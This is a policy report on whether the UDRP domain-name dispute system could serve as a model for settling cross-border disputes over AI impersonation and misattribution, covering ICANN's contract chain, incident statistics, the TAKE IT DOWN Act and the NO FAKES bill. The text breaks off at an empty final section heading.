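# What the domain name dispute system teaches about settling cross-border AI impersonation and misattribution disputes

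## How the domain name dispute policy works

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) lets a trademark owner take a domain name away from someone who registered and used it in bad faith. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, adopted the policy in 1999 and imposes it by contract on everyone who holds a name ending in .com, .org or any other generic ending. Private panels decide the cases from written submissions, mostly without courts, and their authority does not come from a treaty. Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, in *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, counted 116,341 disputes between December 1999 and August 2024.

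That record makes the UDRP a possible model for newer cross-border disputes. People now use AI to imitate the face, voice or name of a real person or organisation without consent (AI impersonation), and AI systems produce text that wrongly attributes words or acts to people (misattribution). AI firms and the platforms that host their models' output also have contracts with their users. Whether they could do what ICANN did depends a good deal on why that worked for domain names.

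### Names, marks and borders

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system is the set of databases that turns a name people can remember, such as wipo.int, into a number such as 192.91.247.53. The ending of a name is its top-level domain. Some top-level domains are generic, like .com, and others belong to countries, like .fr and .jp. A person who wants a .com name buys it from a registrar, a company that ICANN has accredited to sell domain names. The first person to ask for a name gets it, and registrars do not have to check whether it matches somebody's trademark. When the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, consulted on the subject in 1998 and 1999, almost nobody wanted to require this check, because people valued a system that was cheap and fast.

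According to WIPO's *The Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1999), the final report of that consultation, there were nearly 7.2 million domain names by April 1999, and businesses routinely put theirs in advertisements next to their telephone numbers. Unlike a telephone number, a domain name often contains the name of the business, which made it worth taking. Cybersquatting is the usual word for registering a domain name in deliberate, bad-faith abuse of someone else's trademark. In one case that Adjibi and colleagues describe, the holder of a domain name harassed a brand's owner to buy the name back for $5.5 million. In another, a stranger used a domain name containing a cybersecurity firm's trademarks to email people fake job offers.

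Trademark law was poorly suited to domain name disputes because a trademark is a right within a territory, while a domain name works worldwide. Suppose someone in Brazil buys a name containing a French company's trademark from a registrar in the United States. A French judgment may have little effect on the buyer in Brazil, and a Brazilian court may ask what rights the company has there. The American registrar is the only one of the three parties that can change who holds the name, but it will wait for an order from a court it has to obey.

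The third chapter of WIPO's *The Management of Internet Names and Addresses* lists more problems. The same squatter could register the same mark under many domain endings, so the owner might have to sue several times. Courts in different countries could reach opposite results, and in some countries they ruled far too late for a harm that spreads quickly online. Plaintiffs often sued the registration authority as well, though it only ran the database. Because registering a name cost much less than a lawsuit, a squatter could demand a price just below what the owner would pay in legal fees.

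WIPO heard much of this from trademark owners, who had an obvious interest in a quicker process. But the mismatch in price and the patchwork of courts were clear without their testimony. WIPO also noted that participants at all 17 of its consultation meetings agreed that cybersquatting was wrong. The operators of the generic endings already had dispute policies, but these depended on whether a party could produce a trademark certificate. Nobody considered how the holder was using the name, which hurt holders who had a good reason for using it but no certificate.

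The push for something better came from governments. In June 1998 the United States, which was handing management of the domain name system to a new private body, announced that it would seek international support for asking WIPO to develop a uniform approach. After its member states approved, WIPO consulted and presented its report to ICANN, the new body, on 30 April 1999. ICANN's board took up the policy in a resolution of 26 August, *Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy for gTLD Registrars* (1999). On 24 October it directed its staff to put the policy into effect, in *Implementation of Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999).

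WIPO narrowed its proposal considerably between its interim and final reports. It had first proposed a compulsory procedure for any intellectual property dispute over a domain name. Most commentators thought this too broad. They feared that honest holders would have to pay to defend themselves, and that trademark owners would use the procedure to bully people out of names they were entitled to keep. WIPO therefore limited the procedure to cases of deliberate bad faith involving trademarks or service marks (marks for services rather than goods). It left out personality rights, the rights people have in their own name and likeness, partly because the law on them varied more from country to country. WIPO thought it could come back to them later. A UDRP complainant still needs a mark, so a private person whose face or voice somebody copies with AI would be relying on a kind of right that WIPO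 left out.

### The chain of contracts

ICANN has no power to make law, so it makes the UDRP compulsory through contracts. A company that wants to sell names under .com, called a registrar, needs ICANN's accreditation, and ICANN sets the terms. NIPC Law's *Introduction to Domain Name Dispute Resolution* (2015) quotes the clause of the accreditation agreement that requires registrars to comply with the UDRP, including any changes ICANN makes to it. Contracts for particular endings can repeat this requirement. ICANN's *Proposed Unsponsored TLD Agreement* (2003), drawn up for .name, requires registrars to follow the UDRP and to make their customers follow it too.

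The second contract is between the registrar and its customer. Every registration agreement incorporates ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) by reference. In the policy, "we" is the registrar and "you" is the customer who holds the name. The customer declares that, to their knowledge, the name infringes nobody's rights. They also agree to take part in a "mandatory administrative proceeding" if a third party files a complaint, and to let the registrar cancel or transfer the name if a panel decides it should. The customer cannot negotiate these terms. The registrar can change them with ICANN's permission and 30 days' notice, and a customer who dislikes the change can only give up the name, without a refund.

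The trademark owner has no contract with anybody in the chain, but consents to the procedure by filing a complaint. ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013) requires every complaint to end with a signed statement in which the complainant waives all claims against ICANN, the registrar and the registry. The complainant also waives claims against the dispute provider, an organisation that ICANN has approved to administer cases, and against the one or three panelists whom the provider appoints to decide the case, except for deliberate wrongdoing. Finally, the complainant must accept the jurisdiction of a court in at least one of two places, the registrar's principal office or the holder's address, so it cannot contest that court's jurisdiction if the holder loses and sues there to challenge the result.

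This makes a treaty unnecessary because the registrar can carry out a UDRP decision without a foreign state having to recognise it. A court judgment takes effect abroad only if the foreign state is willing to recognise it. Even private arbitration depends on states, because awards are enforced abroad under the New York Convention of 1958, which more than a hundred countries had joined by the time WIPO wrote its report. Under the UDRP, the registrar holds the disputed entry, has promised ICANN to act on panel decisions, and has its customer's advance agreement to change the entry. A party in this position can be called a control point, meaning someone whose cooperation is technically necessary and who can therefore impose decisions and carry them out.

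States still play a part. By 1999, 154 of them belonged to the Paris Convention and 134 were bound by the TRIPS Agreement, two treaties that require their members to protect trademarks. WIPO cited both as foundations for its definition of abuse. The UDRP doesn't rely on a treaty to enforce its decisions, but it enforces a right that most countries had already agreed to respect. Anyone who wants to copy the procedure for AI would have to ask whether the right in question is nearly as settled.

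WIPO rejected a voluntary version because it reasoned that a cybersquatter would never agree to a process cheaper and faster than the litigation deterring the victim. It also insisted that the procedure be uniform across domain endings, since any ending without it would become a haven for cybersquatters. The policy began with .com, .net and .org and now covers over two thousand endings, according to Adjibi and colleagues. To prevent evasion, the holder may not transfer the name to another person or move it to another registrar while a case is pending or for 15 business days afterwards.

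Some commentators in 1999 doubted that the contracts would hold. They said that consumer protection law in certain countries might strike down a compulsory clause, and that it was odd for an agreement between a registrar and its customer to create rights for a third party. WIPO replied that the narrow scope would greatly ease the worry, because only flagrant cases would come in. That reply addresses who would be harmed, but it does not really answer the objection about contract law. WIPO's stronger safeguard was to let both sides keep their right to go to court, which nearly everybody had asked for.

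### What a complainant must prove

The test has three parts, and the complainant has to prove every one of them:

1. the complainant has rights in a trademark or service mark, and the domain name is identical to that mark or confusingly similar to it;
2. the holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name; and
3. the holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

A complainant without a trademark fails at the start. Celebrities can often meet this requirement because their names are also brands. WIPO mentions the rapper Snoop Dogg and the podcast host Alexandra Cooper among those who recovered domain names through its process in 2025.

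On the second point, ICANN listed three defenses for holders. A holder can show that, before hearing of the dispute, they were using the name for a genuine business or had made demonstrable preparations to do so. They can show that people commonly know them by that name, whether or not they own a mark. Or they can show that they are making fair or noncommercial use of the name, without trying to mislead consumers for profit or to tarnish the complainant's mark. A critic's website can qualify, and so can a small firm with a business plan.

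Bad faith is central to the policy, which gives four examples of it: registering a name mainly to sell it to the mark's owner or a competitor for more than it cost, registering it to keep the owner from having it (if the holder makes a habit of this), registering it mainly to disrupt a competitor's business, and using it to draw people to a website for commercial gain by creating confusion with the mark. The first example is more favorable to holders than WIPO's draft, which would have counted an offer to sell the name to the mark's owner for valuable consideration. ICANN instead required that the holder registered the name mainly to sell it for more than the holder's documented out-of-pocket costs. The list is open-ended, which helps victims of email fraud, since a forged invoice sent from a lookalike address does not fit neatly under any of the four examples.

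Because all three parts must be present, the procedure does not cover disputes between two honest parties. Two firms may both own the mark "United" for different goods, but only one of them can have united.com, and the UDRP does not provide a way to decide which. A determined complainant can also fail the test. Adjibi and colleagues cite a company that had tried several times to buy a name and lost its complaint against the holder, who had paid more than $1 million for it.

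A complainant who wins can have the domain name cancelled or transferred. Panels award no damages and do not rule on whether a trademark is valid. WIPO justified these limits by the need for speed, but another advantage is that a registrar can cancel or transfer a name by itself. If a panel could award money, somebody would have to collect it from a person in another country, and the problem of enforcing foreign judgments would return.

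### A phishing case from filing to transfer

Phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender to get money or information, makes up a small part of the caseload by one count. Of the 165,681 names that trademark owners had won in Adjibi and colleagues' data, security scanners had flagged 12,253 (about 7%) as malicious before anybody filed a dispute. That figure surely understates fraud as a whole, since the same researchers point out that automated tools are poor at catching carefully targeted emails. WIPO reports that in one 2025 case the use of a disputed name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. In another, the respondent (the party accused in the complaint) hijacked an email meant for the complainant and continued the conversation from an address that looked like an employee's.

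Suppose someone with an address in Brazil registers a lookalike of the French company's name with the American registrar, then writes to the company's customers asking them to pay their invoices into a new account.

The company, as complainant, first chooses one of five dispute providers, and the choice is entirely its own. It submits the complaint electronically, attaches its trademark certificates and copies of the forged emails, and pays the fee, which WIPO's *Domain Name Dispute Resolution* lists as $1,500 for up to five names and one panelist. The company may well not know who holds the domain name, because registrars now commonly withhold that information from public view. ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), in wording that dates from a 2024 revision, allow a complainant to file against an unidentified respondent and get the contact details from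 the dispute provider afterwards.

The dispute provider then asks the registrar to confirm who holds the name and to lock it. The registrar has two business days to do both, and it may not warn the holder until the lock is on. The lock stops the holder from passing the name to an accomplice. Under ICANN's definition, it freezes the details of holder and registrar but leaves the name working, so the person in Brazil can go on sending invoices for as long as the case lasts. A company that wants the emails to end this week has to persuade the registrar to act under its own terms of service, which the policy allows but does not require.

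The dispute provider then checks the complaint and sends it to the respondent within three calendar days of receiving the fee. It emails the complaint to the registered contacts, to the "postmaster" address at the disputed domain name and to any email address shown on the domain's website. It also sends a written notice by post and fax. These attempts fulfill the provider's duty to notify the respondent, even if the contact details are false. If the complaint is defective, the complainant has five days to correct it.

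From that point the respondent has 20 days to answer, with four more available on request. A fraudster has little to gain by answering. If the respondent doesn't answer, the case is a default, and the panel decides it on the complaint alone, drawing whatever inferences from the silence it considers appropriate. The complainant must still prove the three points to win.

The dispute provider appoints the panel within five days after the response arrives or the deadline for it passes. Unless either side asks for three panelists, the provider appoints one from its published list and the complainant pays the fee. If only the respondent wants three, each side pays half the fee, typically $2,000 each at WIPO. For a three-person panel, each side names three candidates, and the provider tries to appoint one from each side's list. It chooses the third from five names of its own, after hearing which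 of them the parties prefer. Panelists must disclose anything that could cast doubt on their independence.

The panel has 14 days to decide. It works from the documents and holds no hearing, not even by video, unless it finds that an exceptional case requires one. The French company has a strong case because the name imitates its mark, nothing suggests that the holder has a business under that name, and the forged invoices are evidence of bad faith. The panelist writes and signs a reasoned decision, and the dispute provider publishes it online in full, except in rare cases where the panel withholds part of it. If the company had been the one acting in bad faith, by pursuing a name it knew belonged to someone else, the panel would have had to declare that too, in a finding called reverse domain name hijacking. The dispute provider has to publish such a finding, but ICANN attached no fine to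 it.

The dispute provider has three business days to send the decision. The registrar then waits ten business days, as observed at its principal office. During this time the holder can sue the company in the court whose jurisdiction the company accepted when it filed, which here means the United States or Brazil. If the registrar receives proof of a lawsuit, such as a complaint stamped by the court clerk, it leaves the name where it is until the parties settle or the court disposes of the case. Otherwise, it transfers the name to the company. The process takes about two months from filing to transfer if everyone meets the deadlines, but Adjibi and colleagues found that some participants miss them.

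### Rules in force and rules in draft

Those steps follow the current Rules. ICANN's board approved the main text in 2013, and it took effect on 31 July 2015. The 2024 revision, which had a deadline of 21 August 2025, updated the passages on registration data. The policy itself has hardly changed since 1999.

In June 2026 ICANN published drafts that would change both documents, and almost everything new in them concerns intergovernmental organisations, such as UN agencies. The existing chain of contracts suits these organisations poorly because a complainant has to accept the jurisdiction of a court, and they generally have immunity from lawsuits. Many also have no registered trademark. ICANN's draft *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026) would let a domain holder who loses to such an organisation take the case to binding arbitration, where new decision-makers would apply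 the same three-part test afresh. When filing, the organisation would have to agree to arbitration instead of accepting a court's jurisdiction. It could also rely on a name or acronym that it uses in its public work, without registering it as a trademark.

None of this is in force. According to ICANN's *Proposed Implementation of the IGO-INGO Curative Rights Policy Recommendations* (2026), comments closed on 10 August with 17 submissions, and ICANN was still reviewing them in September. WIPO was satisfied with the draft. Others complained that nobody yet knew which institutions would run the arbitrations or what they would charge, a reasonable concern for anyone who might lose the chance to go to court.

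### The caseload

Five dispute providers currently administer UDRP cases, and two of them have handled the great majority. The table shows Adjibi and colleagues' count for December 1999 to August 2024.

| Dispute provider | Home | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO | Switzerland | 70,112 |
| Forum (formerly the National Arbitration Forum) | United States | 38,314 |
| Czech Arbitration Court | Czech Republic | 4,497 |
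| Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre | China | 3,231 |
| Canadian International Internet Dispute Resolution Centre | Canada | 187 |

WIPO announced that 2025 was its busiest year ever. The trade news site Domain Name Wire puts the total at 6,282 cases, slightly more than the 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023. It also reports that WIPO and Forum together produced 8,236 decisions in 2025, eight fewer than the year before. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that decisions across all five dispute providers also fell very slightly.

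The two trends are compatible because WIPO counts the cases that complainants file, while the other trend counts decisions. A decision typically follows about two months after filing, so some cases filed late in 2025 will be decided in 2026, and more than 8% of UDRP cases never reach a decision, usually because the parties settle. WIPO's total also includes disputes under the separate policies of country-code endings that have not adopted the UDRP, such as .fr and .mx. WIPO now serves 87 country-code endings in all and says they account for nearly 10,000 of the more than 80,000 cases it has resolved over 25 years. Its filing count excludes cases brought to the other four dispute providers, which published about 44% of the decisions in 2025.

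The number of domain names covered by decisions fell sharply, from 16,909 in 2024 to 13,739 in 2025. GigaLaw attributes this partly to a few very large cases in 2024 and partly to the growing difficulty of finding out who registered a name. A complaint can cover several names only if the same holder registered them all, which is hard to show without access to the registration data.

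## AI impersonation and misattribution, and where victims can turn now

In a UDRP case, the complainant always accuses somebody of registering and using a domain name in bad faith. Complaints about AI impersonation and misattribution are more varied. The harm can come from a video, an account or a sentence in a stranger's private chat. The party at fault can be a scammer, a careless magazine or the AI company, and sometimes nobody acted in bad faith.

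### What counts as an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, calls the events behind these complaints AI incidents. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). If the harm could plausibly happen but hasn't, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard.

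The word "use" covers fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool that works as its maker intended, and "malfunction" covers a chatbot inventing a criminal conviction. The list of harms does not include damage to reputation, so someone defamed by a chatbot would have to argue that the false statement violated their rights.

The definition identifies events but doesn't settle who is at fault or what they owe, which a dispute procedure needs to do. Perset and colleagues built a reporting framework on it, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries could compare their records. They left what should happen after an incident to other rules. Sorting incidents by who is involved is more useful for seeing whether something like the UDRP could help.

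### Four kinds of dispute

Each dispute involves up to four parties: the victim, the user who operated the AI system, the AI company that supplied it, and the platform that carried the output.

| Dispute | Victim | User | AI company | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned face or voice | The person imitated | Whoever made the clone | Supplied the tool | Hosts the clip |
| A fake account or agent posing as someone | The person or organisation imitated, and anyone deceived | Whoever runs the account | Supplied the model that writes the messages | Hosts the account |
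| A chatbot's false statement about a named person | The person named | Whoever asked the question, often innocently | Produced the statement | Often none |
| A work or act credited to the wrong person | The person wrongly named, or the real author | Whoever requested or published the output | Produced the output | The site that carries it, if any |

The user normally has a contract with the AI company, and another with the platform if they post there. The victim usually has no contract that helps. A singer may well have an account on the site where a clone of her voice appears, but its terms cover her own use of the site, and she has no contract with the person who posted the clone.

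Trademark owners have no contract with the domain holder either, but the UDRP works because the holder agreed to it in advance. An AI procedure would need the same agreement from the user, who may have separate contracts with two unrelated companies. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer may have no account with the AI company to suspend.

#### A cloned face or voice

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the South Korean journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in the country's schools. (A deepfake is a realistic fake image or recording of a real person, usually made with AI.) A public outcry followed, and the government investigated the role of Telegram, a foreign messaging service. South Korea then banned possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes. The law could punish people in South Korea, but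 removing the images from Telegram required the company's cooperation.

Celebrities can bring their own cases. Xiao and colleagues mention legal action by the actress Scarlett Johansson against an AI developer over unauthorized use of her likeness. Pupils and teachers are less likely to have ready access to a lawyer.

Some victims do have a contract with the AI company. Synthesia sells software that makes videos with AI presenters, some modelled on real actors. An actor who licenses their face to such a company can at least point to the terms of the license. Synthesia changed how it develops content after accusations that people were using its technology to misrepresent or exploit actors. After a separate defamatory incident, it restricted content creation to verified business customers and banned topics such as politics and race. An AI company can evidently impose quite strict rules through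 its terms, but Synthesia chose these rules itself, and nobody outside the company decided the complaints.

#### A fake account or agent

Of the items in the table, a fake account is the most similar to a domain name. Both are database entries, and the platform can freeze, delete or hand over the account without asking a foreign court. The comparison is weaker when an AI agent runs the account, because whoever is behind it can open another account and have the agent resume the conversation.

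Prosecutors can sometimes pursue the user directly. Xiao and colleagues cite the arrest of a Massachusetts man for cyberstalking in a case involving AI-made nude images and chatbots that impersonated the victim. Prosecution depends on knowing who the user is and on the user living somewhere the police can go.

Newsroom America (2026) reported in September that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was asking for comments on its rule against impersonating governments and businesses. It was considering whether to change the rule because the way platforms optimize advertising may help impersonation scams spread. The rule's title refers to governments and businesses, so a private person whose name is on a fake account would need some other protection.

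#### A chatbot's false statement

When a chatbot makes a false claim about someone, the AI company itself has produced the claim. The user may have asked an ordinary question and believed the answer. There may be no post to report, and the victim may find out only when an employer or a neighbor mentions the claim.

Victims have one advantage in that the AI company is usually easy to identify and may have money and offices in their country. In a case involving an older technology, a court in Milan ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for the damage its autocomplete suggestions had done to his or her reputation. The entrepreneur did not have to be a customer of the American company to win, though legal fees could easily use up an award of that size.

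Removing the harm is harder. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes between halting a harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and stopping it before it happens (prevention). Transferring a domain name halts the harm and gives the name to the party entitled to it. Deleting one chatbot answer does much less, since the model may generate the same claim for the next person who asks. The AI company would have to change the model or filter its output, and someone would have to check that the change worked.

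#### A work or act credited to the wrong person

Misattribution can have two victims. If a chatbot credits a biologist's discovery to a colleague, the biologist loses credit and the colleague may look like a thief. Publishers can also cause misattribution. The German magazine *Die Aktuelle* ran an AI-generated fake interview, and its editor-in-chief lost the job over it. Even after the dismissal, readers who saw only the interview would still have believed it.

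Background checks can go wrong in a similar way, when one person's record ends up in another person's file. General Information Services and a subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief to customers affected by inaccurate checks, according to Xiao and colleagues, and no court had to rule on the case. Those customers could identify the report and the company that produced it, whereas the biologist may have only a paragraph that somebody pasted into a web page.

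It may be impossible to work out which company's model wrote that paragraph, whereas anyone can look up a domain name's registrar in a few seconds. One AI product may combine data, a base model and later adjustments from several firms. Hopkins and colleagues explain that an AI output generally has no feature that ties it to a particular model provider, and they call watermarking, the attempt to add one, an open problem.

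### What followed 1,060 incidents

Individual cases can mislead readers about how often victims get any redress. Xiao and colleagues tried to count how often they do, using all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that volunteers maintain.

Three researchers first read the incident summaries, noted what people and organisations had done afterwards, and found 671 incidents with a tangible response, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. They drew 200 of these at random and sorted the responses into ten categories. Another 20 incidents produced no new category. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then processed the summaries and linked articles for the whole collection, marking which responses were present and who had carried them out. The table shows six of the ten categories.

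| Response | Incidents | Share | Most frequent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Legal action | 176 | 16.6% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% | AI companies (97) |
| Fines, criminal charges or dismissals | 114 | 10.8% | Regulators and governments (101) |
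| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | AI companies (53) |

The party responsible made a statement in about half of the incidents, while victims received compensation in about one in sixteen. The figure for investigations is also less encouraging than it looks, because journalists carried out 77 of them and AI companies examined their own conduct in 72. The design company Figma reviewed an AI feature suspected of copying other people's designs but never fully disclosed its findings.

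Victims of impersonation are mostly people harmed by a system they did not use themselves. Xiao and colleagues counted these non-users separately from users, and non-users hardly appear in the study. They started legal action in 27 incidents and joined a public outcry in a few more, but had no recorded part in compensation, redesign or policy changes.

The exact percentages are imprecise. When three people coded a sample of 200 incidents by hand, GPT-4 Turbo matched them 87% of the time on the type of response and 79% of the time on who was responsible for it. If the 13% error rate applied evenly across the collection, which it may well not, the model would have misjudged about 138 incidents on any given response, more than twice the number in which it found compensation. The gap between statements and compensation is large enough that it would remain even with a good deal of error, but the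 difference between 10.8% and 11.4% is too small to be meaningful.

The collection also covers more than impersonation disputes, including car crashes, facial recognition and biased hiring tools. Most of it comes from news reports, which would often miss private settlements, so the study understates compensation. But incidents that reach the news are probably more likely to attract a regulator or a lawyer, so an ordinary victim's chances may be worse than the table suggests. Many of the lawsuits were unfinished when the researchers looked.

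Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, looked more closely at 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those responsible for an AI system. They chose the cases for variety, so the study can't provide success rates. It does show what complainants may face: organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information or made small concessions to buy time. Victories were often partial or reversible. The UDRP avoids much of this because a respondent who doesn't reply defaults, and the case proceeds on a fixed timetable.

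### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Americans now have a fast remedy for one type of impersonation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images when victims ask.

The removal duty applies to social media, messaging services, and apps and websites for sharing images or videos. The FTC (2026) told businesses that a platform has 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the agency began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026. It can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. It also suggested that platforms give each request a number so victims can follow its progress.

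Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, reminding them of their obligations. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for reporting platforms that ignore requests or have no process for receiving them. Newsroom America listed warning letters to a dozen websites the day after enforcement began. In September the agency was still giving the public instructions for complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026).

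A victim doesn't have to identify the person who made the image, hire a lawyer or pay a fee, and 48 hours is far shorter than the roughly two months a UDRP case takes. If the platform refuses, though, the victim gets no ruling of their own. They can report the platform and hope that the FTC takes it up, but a civil penalty wouldn't compensate them.

The Act is also narrow. Suppose a user in Brazil uses an American platform to post a video in which a French teacher appears to recommend a fraudulent investment. The removal duty doesn't apply because the teacher is fully dressed. It also doesn't cover a cloned voice on its own, a fake account without intimate images, or a false statement in text. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so a victim may have to report an altered version separately.

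Pictures that sexualize someone without nudity may also fall outside it. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, describes the widely promoted use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to put real people, including children, in bathing suits. Minnesota instead passed a law against the "nudification" tools that make such pictures. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick, who has no sympathy for the tools or for Musk, thinks the company has a good case because the law is far too broad. A state that puts the responsibility on AI companies can therefore expect to defend the rule in court.

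### The NO FAKES bill

A second proposal, the NO FAKES bill, would help the French teacher by giving every individual a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), by the law firm Manatt, describes current protection in the United States as a patchwork of state laws. Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the current version of the bill, the fourth in about three years, on 20 May 2026.

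The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) protects people against a "digital replica", meaning a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that others can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. The term also covers real recordings that somebody has fundamentally altered. The act defines an individual as any human being, living or dead, so a company can't claim the right for itself.

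The bill borrows its procedure from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 US law under which copyright owners ask websites to remove copied material. The Senate's Judiciary Committee amended the bill in June, so some details of the May version may have changed. Under that version, the teacher's case would go roughly like this:

1. The teacher sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the video and declares a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized.
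2. The platform removes the video as soon as it feasibly can. If it mainly hosts users' uploads, it must also remove later copies whose digital fingerprint matches.
3. The user in Brazil may send a counter-notice, with a notarized signature and a statement under penalty of perjury. The user must supply an address and accept the jurisdiction of a US court.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the teacher. If the teacher doesn't sue, the platform can restore the video after 14 days.

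The counter-notice is new. Earlier versions gave the person who posted the material no formal way to object, and groups that campaign for an open internet criticized this. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) confirms that the counter-notice and the 14-day period survived the committee's changes. A penalty for knowingly filing a false counter-notice also survived, set at $25,000 or the actual damages plus fees, whichever is greater. The May version applied the same penalty to false removal notices.

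This system is quick because nobody has to decide who is right. The platform removes the video when it receives a notice and may restore it when it receives a counter-notice, and a neutral decision-maker hears the dispute only if somebody sues. Under the UDRP, the registrar leaves the domain name with its holder until a panel has read both sides. The bill is better than the UDRP for the victim of an obvious fraud, since a counter-notice requires visiting a notary and submitting to an American court, which a swindler is unlikely to do. If the swindler does send one, the French teacher has 14 days to sue in the United States. An honest satirist in Brazil is worse off under the bill, because he has to meet the same requirements to get a video back, even though the bill exempts parody and comment.

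A victim who wants money would have to sue in any case. The May version set minimum damages of $5,000 per work against an individual. For a platform, the minimum was $25,000 if it had made a good-faith effort to comply, and damages could reach $750,000 if it had not. The May version also let victims ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the user, but this would help only as far as the platform knows who the user is.

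Most AI companies would face little risk of liability under the May version. It made the supplier of a tool liable if the tool's main purpose was to produce unauthorized replicas of specific people, if the tool had little other commercial use, or if the supplier marketed it for that purpose. The supplier of a general-purpose video generator would normally not be liable, even if the teacher could prove that the user had made the fake with it.

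The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), an announcement by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. On 30 September, Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz said the bill wasn't ready and might apply to satire or the AI-made images that Trump shares. Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

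The bill can still pass after Cruz's objection, but its sponsors need time for an ordinary debate and vote. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again. Some opponents would welcome that. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

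### Misattribution and defendants abroad

Neither measure would help the biologist whose discovery a chatbot credits to a colleague. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images, and the NO FAKES bill covers faces and voices. Neither covers a false accusation in text, an invented quotation or a fake account that uses only somebody's name. Victims in these cases must rely on general defamation, privacy, data protection or copyright law, which differs from country to country, and they usually have to go to court to use it. WIPO described the same conditions for trademark owners in 1999, although trademark owners had the advantage of a right that most countries recognized in similar terms.

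Where a company operates matters as much as the type of harm. The Milan entrepreneur could collect from Google because Google does business in Italy. Pi and colleagues report that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, did not comply with fines under the EU's data protection law, and that European regulators struggled to enforce them because the company had no establishment or assets in the EU. Sweden's privacy authority did fine the Swedish national police for using Clearview's system without proper authorization. An ordinary complainant has fewer means of pressure than a regulator and is likely to do worse against a company with no establishment or assets in the complainant's country.

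The same problem would arise with American law. The FTC can pressure the 15 companies that received its letters, but a small website abroad with no American assets could ignore the 48-hour deadline, as Clearview ignored its fines. Under the NO FAKES bill, a US court could award the French teacher $5,000 against the user in Brazil, but a Brazilian court would then have to decide whether to enforce the judgment.

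The teacher's best chance today is to report the video under the platform's rules against impersonation. The platform can remove it within minutes wherever the user lives, but it can also refuse. In the EU, an independent dispute body could then review the refusal, but its decision would not bind the platform.

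## Three views on a contract-based procedure for AI harms

The French teacher would have a stronger position if the platform had promised in advance to carry out an independent decision, as registrars promise ICANN. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the UDRP to AI impersonation or misattribution. Writers have proposed similar procedures for social media usernames, copyright and online shopping, and others have debated whether ICANN is a good model for governing AI in general.

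Arguments about older internet disputes can be extended to support two of the three views. One is that a procedure for AI harms should copy the UDRP, and the other is that it should keep the UDRP's contracts but change who chooses and pays the decision-makers. The third view, that the matter should be left to legislatures, regulators and courts, comes mostly from people writing about deepfakes and AI directly.

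### Copying the UDRP

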